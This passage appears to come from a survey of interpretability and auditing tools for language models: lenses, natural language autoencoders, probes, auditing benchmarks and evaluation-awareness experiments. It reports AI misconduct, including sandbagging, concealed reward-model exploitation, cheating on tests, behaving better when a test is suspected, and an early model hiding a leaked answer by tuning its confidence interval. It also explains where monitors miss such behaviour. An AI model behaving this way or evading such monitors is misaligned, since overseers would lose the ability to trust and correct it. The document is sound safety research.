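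The researchers also removed the most active J-space contents throughout the text. Performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero, but the model still wrote fluently and classified sentiment about as well as before. In another test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it kept writing in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

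The model therefore uses the fact that the text is Spanish in at least two ways, and the J-lens vector controls only one of them. This helps us understand the model, but it is worrying for monitoring because information can guide the output without passing through the directions that the lens reads.

### What the lens misses

Another experiment shows the same problem without an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When they asked for the part of speech instead, the label appeared in the lens at three positions in the same passage. The model needed the property both times, so it may be using a concept even when the word for it doesn't appear in the lens.

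Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch misaligned behaviour. A behaviour that training has strongly reinforced might run automatically, as the Spanish text did. A plan might also centre on a concept with no single-token name. The lens has one vector per token, so "prompt injection" can appear only as separate words such as "injection" and "fake", though the researchers have tried extending it to longer phrases.

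In roughly the first third of the model, the readings are mostly noise. The experiments don't show whether these layers hold nothing that the model could put into words or store it in a form that the averaged Jacobian can't detect. The lens is also only a first-order approximation. In the example with the threshold at 0.5, ignoring the jump helped because the aim was to find what the activation held at that moment. But the lens would miss a concept that affects the output only through such a jump.

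Nanda also expects many false positives, both from errors in the vectors and from people reading too much into lists of suggestive words. He thinks errors in the vectors matter more when researchers intervene, because a swap also adds whatever else the imperfect vector contains. He recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then have to test with other methods.

### Replications on open models

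Nanda and two junior researchers built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from 25 prompts of 128 tokens each. Swaps had only a weak effect on what the model reported. The lens also detected, with moderate success, concepts that the researchers had told the model to keep in mind while it copied unrelated text. Their results on multilingual prompts and misspelled words matched the original findings.

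The results for reasoning were less encouraging. Swapping the intermediate step on two-step factual questions changed the answer, but swapping the answer directly always worked better, so the simpler explanation could still be true of Qwen. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and involved closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The tests on rhyme planning and multi-step arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiments or because Qwen is a weaker model. Outside Claude, there is decent evidence that the lens reads meaningful concepts, but much less evidence that swapping them redirects a chain of reasoning.

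The Qwen experiments also show how much the readings depend on the vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". This token tended to appear in the lens on ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and lines of poetry. Steering against it and three similar tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns and rhymes. The researchers chose the prompts by hand and describe the finding as preliminary. If it holds, the lens could miss the same state in another model whose English vocabulary has no such token.

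### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder can describe a concept that has no single-token name, because it writes in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the activation verbalizer, receives a prompt asking for a description $z$ of an activation $h$, with $h$ replacing one token's starting vector. The second, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one $h$ came from. It estimates $h$ from $z$, without access to $h$ or the original text.

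The reward for a description is

$$r(h, z) = -\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

where AR is the reconstructor. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely, and at the same time the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the current descriptions. The researchers measure progress by the share of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

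where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first have Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. Both copies train on these guesses, which typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8. They train on the guesses first because some early runs that skipped this step ended in garbled text, even as reconstruction improved.

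### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

A false description can earn a high reward, because the reward depends only on whether the reconstructor can use the description. If the verbalizer wrote "Berlin" for every activation about Paris and "Paris" for every activation about Berlin, the reconstructor could learn to swap the names back, and the false descriptions would still earn a perfect score.

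Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for another kind of hidden code, which carries information in the wording or layout rather than the meaning. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the words mean. But these tests can't detect consistent falsehoods, because a French translation would preserve the mistake about Paris.

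*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model. The researchers trained one autoencoder normally and another on descriptions that they had told Claude to make false. After reinforcement learning, the second reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the first's 0.70, but only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. The normal autoencoder had started at 21%, so its descriptions became less accurate as its reconstruction improved.

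A likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each description, which is about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Most of the score may therefore come from identifying the last word, which reveals little about any hidden reasoning.

Training removes text that doesn't help the reconstructor. When the researchers added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every starting description, it disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. But training doesn't create the same pressure to remove a false statement that helps the reconstructor.

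The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 is more accurate. In the same study, 64% of its claims about the theme of the text held up, compared with 28% for names and other entities and 24% for specific details. Yet its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen autoencoder. The comparison is rough because different judges assessed the claims on different texts, but it fits the conclusion that FVE is a poor measure of whether the claims are true.

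Errors in the descriptions tend to be related to the passage's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus autoencoder named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and distrusting details.

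All these accuracy figures are for claims about the input text, which a judge can check against that text. When a description attributes a suspicion or a plan to the model, the judge has no text to check it against, so the accuracy of such claims could be higher or lower than 64%.

### Testing a description by editing it

Researchers can check such a claim by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description at the line break referred to a rabbit, and the model usually ended its own line with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and used the difference as a steering vector, with its strength set relative to the length of the original activation. At a high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared and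 "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The experiment also doesn't show whether steering changed a plan or only promoted words related to mice.

A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the resulting vector led the model to give odd numbers more often than a random vector did. The edit didn't name any number, so this result is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

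The verbalizer can also make inferences that the model has not made. Given an activation that represents only a spider and a question about legs, it could work out "eight" and report that the model had reached that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which resembles the tuned lens's tendency to decode an output before the model has computed it. A J-lens reading is much less prone to this error because the lens applies one fixed matrix and has no additional layers that could compute further inferences.

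The autoencoder also takes more compute than the J-lens. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, and each description takes about 500 tokens to write. Running the autoencoder on every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens, whereas the J-lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer. An auditor could therefore scan a whole transcript with the lens and use the autoencoder on the passages that stand out. Nanda counts agreement between the two as some confirmation, but notes that both rely on how the model represents its vocabulary, so they could make the same errors.

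## Measuring how well the tools catch known faults

When a natural language autoencoder attributes a hidden plan to Claude, nobody can check directly whether Claude had one. To find out how often such tools are right, researchers train a model to have a specific fault, then test whether an auditor who doesn't know the fault can use the tools to find it.

### Planting a fault

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 faults. The faults include subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and inventing citations on AI safety.

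The researchers planted each fault in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of the models revealed their fault when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers trained them not to, using either corrected answers alone or a stricter method that also penalised revealing answers. Fourteen faults, two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them give the 56 models. All of them still showed their fault more strongly than the original Llama did.

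Researchers know which faults were planted in these models, so they can measure how often a tool finds them. That success rate applies to real faults only if they leave similar traces, which is uncertain. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, so planted faults may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually over ordinary training.

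The benchmark also can't measure false alarms because every model in it has a fault, so an auditor who suspected every model would not be penalized.

### The hidden-objective game

The best-known planted fault is a hidden objective that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model first read documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the separate networks that score a language model's answers during training. The biases ranged from favoring chocolate in recipes to marking down advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

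To win, the auditor has to discover the common cause of the odd habits, not just a single habit such as the chocolate. The cause is that the model is exploiting what it has learned about reward models.

Four teams of people investigated the model, and three found the objective. Some auditors could only query the model (black-box access), while others could also examine its internals (white-box access). Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't repeat the investigation once they know the answer, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues replaced the teams with AI agents later in 2025. Agents with a sparse autoencoder succeeded if it had been trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the fake study, but failed if it had been trained on other text. The autoencoder may therefore have mainly helped the agents search for incriminating training data. A real auditor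 may not have such data, and it may not exist.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder, both trained only on generic text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to training data found the objective 12–15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of the activations that mentioned known biases of reward models.

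This is a real improvement, though the agents still failed in about six runs out of seven. Three details of the setup also helped. First, the researchers read a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. A natural language autoencoder for a later layer never mentioned reward models, and an auditor facing an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to read. Second, the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights contained traces of the documents, which is legitimate because an auditor could do the same. Third, the researchers changed the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, after finding that the old rules gave it too little credit. This change seems fair, but it favours the new tool.

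The interpretability tools didn't help in some versions of the game. The sparse autoencoder didn't help reliably in any of them, because it had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, searching for "reward model" usually found the fake study almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder was more of a distraction than a help. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they mostly looked in the wrong part, and the natural language autoencoder did raise their success rate.

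### The Jacobian lens on two faulty models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests the Jacobian lens on the same hidden objective. The researchers read the lens at the start of the model's answer and checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 words. Both appeared regularly, even on neutral prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither appeared in a version of the model without the objective, and the older logit lens showed neither word in the faulty model.

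The second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by exploiting flaws in the tests that score its code. The researchers compared versions from four stages of its training: a clean version, one trained on documents about cheating, one that then learned to cheat while training on programming tasks, and one that later received safety training. They gave each version 40 ordinary programming requests, such as writing a function to validate credit-card numbers, and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" among the top ten. At the first word of the answer, the clean version had almost none of these words, while the other three had many.

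The contrast with the clean versions is clear, but its cause is less clear. The words were already common after the model had been trained on documents about cheating, before it learned to cheat through practice, so they may partly reflect those documents rather than how the model was disposed to behave. A good control would be a model that was trained on the same documents but behaved well.

On requests unrelated to programming, the lens showed no signal at any stage. The researchers point out that the fault is specific to programming, which fits the final version. But the version before safety training had become misaligned more broadly, so the lens may have missed something there.

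Someone who already knew the faults chose which words to count. An auditor who didn't know them would have to notice "bias" among 25 mostly ordinary words at each of many layers. The lens is therefore more convincing as a way to check for a suspected fault than as a way to find faults no one suspects.

### Tools compared on 56 models

AuditBench allows a broader comparison. In each run, an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its fault. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each model had 16 runs, and each figure in the table is based on 896 runs in total.

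| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| nothing | 35.5% |
| raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| a helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| a helper that writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| the same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
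| steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, but much of their advantage comes from how the researchers made the models. On models trained on documents, the best tool's success rate was 86.6% with the weaker concealment and 82.6% with the stricter one. The four groups of models are equal in size, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. A model asked to continue raw text tends to reproduce documents it was trained on, and a real fault is unlikely to be described in 40,000 training documents.

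The five white-box interpretability tools helped in only one of the four groups, the models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the weaker concealment, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points in the groups with the stricter concealment. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit in any group.

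Even the gain in the first group is uncertain. Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools on 12 of the models, all with the weaker concealment, and six of those 12 are among the 14 where interpretability helped. One of the six, a model that is sceptical of laws regulating AI, is also their main example of autoencoders helping. The agent identified this fault in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 of 16 with autoencoder features about regulation and AI governance, and in 15 of 16 with either of two black-box tools.

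The agents often had the right evidence and failed to use it. For example, one model wrote code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering, by contrast, did harm because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.

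AuditBench measures each tool together with one agent, so the low scores for interpretability partly reflect that agent's limits, and a better auditor might get more out of the same tools. But long, noisy output also takes a human auditor time to read, so the comparison with chat is still the right one.

### Looking for what other models lack

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's features without showing which of them are unusual. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, address this by comparing a new model with a panel of others. They train one dictionary of 65,536 features on four models at once. To audit a new model, they run all five on the same text and fit a linear map $D$ that predicts the new model's activation $h$ from the panel's feature strengths $z$. What the map can't predict,

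$$r = h - Dz,$$

is the residual, and a second sparse autoencoder divides it into features of its own. A fault that only the new model has should appear among these.

Wu and Che planted three objectives in each of two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Intervening on the residual features reduced the planted behaviour to zero in every case. In a separate check with three random seeds per model, the feature for the planted objective ranked first every time. Neither an ordinary autoencoder nor a method that compares two models directly ranked it first, though Wu and Che ran this comparison only on Mistral.

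The objectives are about as easy as they could be for this method, because normal models don't do things like advertise an imaginary dessert. Flattery would be much harder to detect, because if the panel models flatter too, the shared dictionary captures it and nothing unusual remains in the residual.

The residual is also large, containing 59% of the variance of Mistral's activations and 73% of Qwen's, compared with 31–53% for the models in the panels. Most of it is presumably ordinary content that the map failed to capture. In Qwen, Wu and Che also found unplanted features related to emergency powers and restrictions on the media, and steering along them changed how the model framed political questions. They present this only as a difference from the panel. Calling it a fault would require a separate judgement about how a model should discuss these subjects.

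### A game with innocent models

The UK AI Security Institute ran a game that does count false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. A model that hides a dangerous ability in a safety test could reach the public with too few safeguards.

One team prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Two were sandbagging, meaning they did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, so the referee could confirm that they still had the ability. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as switching languages. A second team had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging. In this phase it could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes, but it couldn't train the models.

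The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three innocent models. Declaring every model innocent would have scored three out of five. The team did poorly mainly because it relied on transcripts and prompting, in which the innocent models' habits looked suspicious.

The team then had a further 80 person-hours in which it could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, including the one the team had missed. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, and the team ended with two right out of five. This was the most successful technique in the game for both removing and detecting sandbagging, though all the detection techniques did poorly.

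The game had only one detecting team and a few models, so it can't give reliable detection rates. After the game, Taylor and colleagues also tried autoencoders and probes trained specifically for sandbagging, and both showed promise. By then everyone knew which models were sandbagging, so these results don't show that the techniques would have worked during the game. The game does show that a method can perform well on faulty models and still be unusable because it also flags models without the fault.

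### Probes that run all the time

Auditing games involve days of work on one model, but monitoring a model in use requires a tool that can check every conversation. A probe can do this because it needs only one dot product with an activation the model has already computed. A natural language autoencoder takes too much compute to run on every conversation.

A deception probe learns from labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers. Its main weakness is that these examples don't cover every kind of deception that occurs in deployment. For example, Ying and colleagues' truth probes largely failed on sycophantic lies.

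In the sandbagging game, the deception probes correctly flagged one of the two sandbaggers across many tests, which transcripts and prompting had not done. The probes also falsely flagged innocent models with odd habits. Taylor and colleagues struggled to decide what score should count as suspicious, because that depends on which ordinary text they used for comparison. They also couldn't confirm during the game that the probes were measuring deception.

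The comparison text matters a lot. Suppose scores on ordinary text follow a bell curve, and we set the threshold so that 1% exceed it. If a harmless habit raises all of a model's scores by one standard deviation, 9% will exceed the threshold, and the model will look nine times as deceptive as it should.

The missed sandbagger is weaker evidence against probes than it seems, because the first team trained the models directly to underperform, and such models may never represent their wrong answers as deceptive. A model that underperforms in pursuit of a goal might be easier or harder for a probe to detect. More generally, any detector may fail on a model that someone has trained or prompted to evade it.

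Sparse autoencoder features are an alternative to a plain probe. In principle, they can be learned without labelled examples of deception, and a person can check what a feature responds to before relying on it. According to Astral Codex Ten, however, attempts to use them for tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. This is a commentator's summary rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the poor results for autoencoders in the hidden-objective game and in AuditBench.

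This may be because a probe can use any direction in the activation, including whatever the autoencoder's reconstruction leaves out, and is trained to find the direction that best separates the labelled examples. The autoencoder's features are trained to reconstruct activations from ordinary text, where deception is rare. Feature splitting makes this worse, since each narrow feature may catch only some cases. A plain probe is therefore the sensible default when labelled examples exist. The features are more useful for finding out what the probe has learned. Palit and colleagues used them to show that a toxicity probe was responding mainly to insults and swear words.

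### When bad cases are rare

Two of the five models in the sandbagging game were guilty. In deployment, the share of bad conversations is likely to be far smaller, and this changes what an alert means. Suppose 100 transcripts in a million are bad, and a probe catches 95% of them with false alarms on 1% of the rest. It raises 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.94% of its alerts are real. In general, the share is

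$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1 - p)},$$

where $p$ is the proportion of bad transcripts, $s$ the share of them that the probe catches and $f$ the false alarm rate. Catching all 100 would raise the share only to 0.99%. Lowering the false alarm rate helps much more, and the simplest way to do that is to raise the threshold.

The number of bad transcripts this loses depends on how the scores are distributed. The table assumes that the scores of good and bad transcripts follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that the probe catches 95% of bad transcripts at a false alarm rate of 1%. Such a probe has an AUROC of 0.997, which looks nearly perfect.

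| False alarm rate | Bad transcripts caught, of 100 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 37% |
| 0.001% | 38 | 10 | 79% |

A reviewer who can handle 160 alerts would choose the third row and miss 40 of the 100 bad transcripts. The AUROC does not show this because it averages over all thresholds, most of which are irrelevant here.

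The third row is also hard to verify. A test on 1,000 harmless transcripts can't distinguish a false alarm rate of 0.01% from one of 0.1%, since either could easily produce no false alarms. Even if a probe raises no alarm on 30,000 harmless transcripts, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is still about 0.01%. Those transcripts also have to resemble the ones in deployment, including conversations that discuss deception without being deceptive, such as help with a crime novel.

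Another option is to keep the low threshold and send every alert to a slower check, such as a second model that reads the transcript. If that check keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 86 true and 100 false alerts remain, so nearly half are real. This assumes the two checks' errors are unrelated. If both wrongly flag the crime novel, the second check removes far fewer false alerts.

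Unreliable alerts can still help a reviewer learn whether a model has a fault at all. A reviewer who reads 300 transcripts at random from the million has about a 3% chance of seeing a bad one. Reading 300 of the probe's alerts at the lowest threshold raises that chance to 94%, even though fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. But automatically blocking every conversation that triggers an alert would interrupt about 105 harmless conversations for each bad one.

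## Checking a model before release and after an incident

Before releasing a model, developers put it in staged situations to see whether it lies, helps criminals or resists being shut down. A model that recognises the staging may behave better than it would with real users, so the results may overstate how safe it is. Since 2025 Anthropic has used concept vectors to estimate how much this evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour. It publishes the estimates in system cards, the testing reports that accompany its models.

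In the system card for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls the model's awareness of being tested "verbalised" if the model mentions a test in its answer or reasoning, and "latent" if its activations suggest that it suspects one. Latent awareness is the harder problem when the model doesn't mention the test, because someone reading the transcript has no reason to discount the result.

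### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the basic experiment, which later cards repeat with some changes:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in whether a test is under way. In one pair, an AI is either "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" or simply "having a conversation with a user".
2. Record the activations on both prompts and subtract one from the other to get a concept vector $v$.
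3. Run the usual behavioural tests while pushing the activations away from $v$.
4. Repeat the tests with control vectors that have nothing to do with testing.
5. Compare how often the model misbehaves in each condition.

Step 3 is steering in reverse, with the strength given as a fraction of the activations' average length.

The controls are needed because any such push takes the model outside its normal operation, which could make it misbehave regardless of what the vector represents. For Opus 4.5, the controls were random autoencoder features. Later cards use vectors computed from differences between sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of tests normally, 7% with suppression and 5% with the average control vector. At most two of the three extra percentage points can be due to the concept. If individual control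 vectors give rates from 3% to 7%, even those two points may be chance.

The strength was 0.25 at one middle layer for Opus 4.5 and 0.1 at every layer for later models. Each was roughly the highest strength that rarely produced strange outputs. A push at right angles to the activation turns it by 14 degrees at a strength of 0.25 and by 6 degrees at 0.1. The later setting isn't necessarily weaker, though, because each layer's push stays in the residual stream and adds to the next one. Effect sizes are therefore hard to compare between cards.

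Most of the results come from automated audits, in which one AI model simulates the users and tools the tested model interacts with. An AI model also scores the transcripts. Anthropic also used biology questions that a model might deliberately answer worse than it could, and fixed scenarios, including one in which the model could blackmail someone.

### Results from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.8

In the first study in the series, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), suppressing evaluation awareness made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased its misbehaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that features for evaluation awareness had also become much more active on alignment tests during Sonnet 4.5's training. Some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour therefore probably depended on recognising tests.

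The table summarises the audits of four later models.

| Model | Effect of suppression on misbehaviour | Effect of the control vectors | What increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | modest rise with most vectors | similar but weaker | mildly concerning behaviour already seen in ordinary tests |
| Opus 4.6 | moderate rise with one vector of four | much smaller | mainly help with misuse and obedience to harmful system prompts |
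| Mythos Preview | moderate rise with all three vectors | smaller or not significant | mainly help with misuse |
| Opus 4.8 | moderate rise | one control cut mentions of tests about as much as the real vectors did | help with misuse, unprompted deception, unfaithful reasoning, omissions |

For Opus 4.5, the clearest sign of an effect was in the blackmail scenario, where suppressing some vectors slightly increased misbehaviour and suppressing random features didn't. Two similar scenarios, about sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, showed no change. In another test, a system prompt asked the model to mislead a user subtly. Under suppression, the model sometimes failed to tell the user about the prompt, though it didn't give harmful advice. But suppressing some vectors improved the model's behaviour, and suppressing random ones sometimes changed the scores by as much, so many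 of these differences may be noise.

In Opus 4.6, the vector that worked came from the pair about testing and conversation. Trying four vectors at the usual 5% significance level gives about a 19% chance of at least one false positive, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the same vector also reduced mentions of tests. With suppression, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 normally does, but less often than Sonnet 4.5.

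In the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios, Opus 4.6 almost never misbehaved, even when suppression had greatly reduced how often it mentioned being tested. Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, which it then called an activation oracle, to check whether the model still suspected a test in the blackmail scenario. Suppression had nearly eliminated spoken awareness of the test, but the model was still aware of it without saying so at a fairly high rate. Its good behavior therefore doesn't show how it would act if it believed the situation was real.

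Anthropic's counting method may exaggerate how much awareness remained. Anthropic took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the verbalizer's description of any one of them mentioned a test. If the verbalizer wrongly mentions tests on 2% of tokens, and these errors are independent, then 64% of transcripts from a model with no awareness of being tested would count as aware.

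Mythos Preview misbehaved less under suppression than Opus 4.6 does normally. Its deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The experiments used an early version of the model, so they are only indirect evidence about the version Anthropic released.

Suppression also didn't significantly change how well Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 answered the biology questions, and neither did suppressing refusal vectors. This is some evidence that the models weren't hiding knowledge on those questions. The official tests for dangerous capabilities are different, and a model could still underperform on them.

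### What else the vector may remove

Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase in help with misuse. If Opus 4.6 refuses harmful requests partly because they look like tests, it may help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Alternatively, checking whether a request looks like a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. A criminal's contrived cover story would then look like a test too, and the model would refuse it as well. In that case, suppression disables a defence that also works in deployment, and the ordinary test results were accurate.

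Some evidence supports the second reading. In a transcript from training, Opus 4.6 listed possible explanations for a strange conversation, including creative writing, a "social engineering test", a real person in distress and someone testing its limits. The same list included both an evaluator and a manipulative user as possibilities. Anthropic also suspects that Opus 4.5 mentions tests partly because its training taught it to think about why users ask for things.

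A small example shows how the experiment could mix the two. Suppose one coordinate of an activation represents "this is a test" and another "this person is trying to trick me". If the testing prompts raise both, the concept vector might be (0.8, 0.6). In a real attempt at misuse, the activation might be (0, 1), with no suspicion of a test. Subtracting half of the concept vector gives (−0.4, 0.7), so the model's suspicion of the user has dropped by 30%. Control vectors about trains can't reveal this problem, because they show the effect of a random disturbance, not the effect of removing part of a related and useful concept.

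*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* (2026), a commentary on the card, says it shouldn't be difficult to test which reading is right. Researchers could take misuse attempts from real use, keep only those with no sign of latent awareness of a test, and apply the same suppression. If the model became more willing to help, the vector must be removing something other than that awareness. Researchers could also add a control vector for distrust of the user, or remove that direction from the awareness vector and repeat the audits.

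If a model were hiding its own goals from testers, suppression should increase its power-seeking and self-preservation as well as its help with misuse. In Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, suppression had small effects on power-seeking and self-preservation. The second reading therefore seems likely to explain much of the increase in those two models, though nobody has established this.

This explanation fits the results for Opus 4.8 less well, because unprompted deception and important omissions also increased, and neither should depend on recognising a malicious user. Anthropic suggests in the model's card that evaluation awareness may make it slightly more honest and thorough. If so, the model is somewhat less honest in ordinary use than its honesty scores indicate.

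### Suspicion that never reaches the text

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also estimated how often the model suspects a test without mentioning it. Researchers discarded audit scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring, then applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns. Another model judged whether the verbalizer's description referred to a test. It classified 83.0% of turns as showing no awareness, 9.4% as ambiguous and 7.6% as showing awareness, which was mostly unspoken.

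For comparison, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from 465 internal sessions of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Seven turns, about 0.3%, showed latent awareness and none showed spoken awareness. The verbalizer therefore doesn't mention tests everywhere. However, the audits deal with shutdown threats, crime and people in distress, while the comparison sessions consist of programming. Anthropic acknowledges that the rate could be higher in real conversations with higher stakes.

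In one audit, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal online market, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, citing nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer described the scene as a safety evaluation. But the scene was so implausible that the verbalizer may have inferred this on its own.

Anthropic also built a probe from prompts that described a test and prompts that didn't. The probe's scores correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results, so they give limited support to the 7.6% figure, which is best treated as a rough estimate.

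Faults in the environment can also trigger evaluation awareness. During the training of Opus 4.6, features for evaluation awareness were active for relevant reasons in about one transcript in 1,000. Examples included a task with an empty database and a request to prove a false theorem. Fixing faulty tasks might therefore reduce the problem without intervening on the activations.

### What internal evidence adds to a transcript

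The same cards use internal evidence to explain particular failures. In one audit, a tool returned 492 to Opus 4.6 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, which suggested that the model was lying.

An attribution graph gave a less worrying explanation. The model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and that result outweighed the tool's output when the model wrote its answer. The deception features activated after it had written the number. The verbalizer then described the answer as deceptive, and when researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure". The model therefore seems to have made the substitution without intending to deceive, then recognised that the report was false and left it uncorrected. Researchers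 couldn't have distinguished these two steps from the transcript alone.

Internal evidence can also correct an obvious guess about why a model behaved as it did. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered in Russian when a user wrote in English, "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here drinking vodka". A feature for Russia became active at the word "next", well before "vodka", and the verbalizer described the user's English as probably translated from Russian. A reader with only the text would probably guess that the word "vodka" triggered the Russian reply.

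Anthropic describes more serious episodes in early versions of Mythos Preview. In one, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote too broad a search, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Once it had seen the answer, features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from, and widened the confidence interval so that it would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

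The model wrote those last words itself, so the transcript already showed the cover-up. The activations mainly added evidence about when the cover-up began. The timing matters because developers should address an accidental search with better access controls, but a decision to conceal the leak with changes in training.

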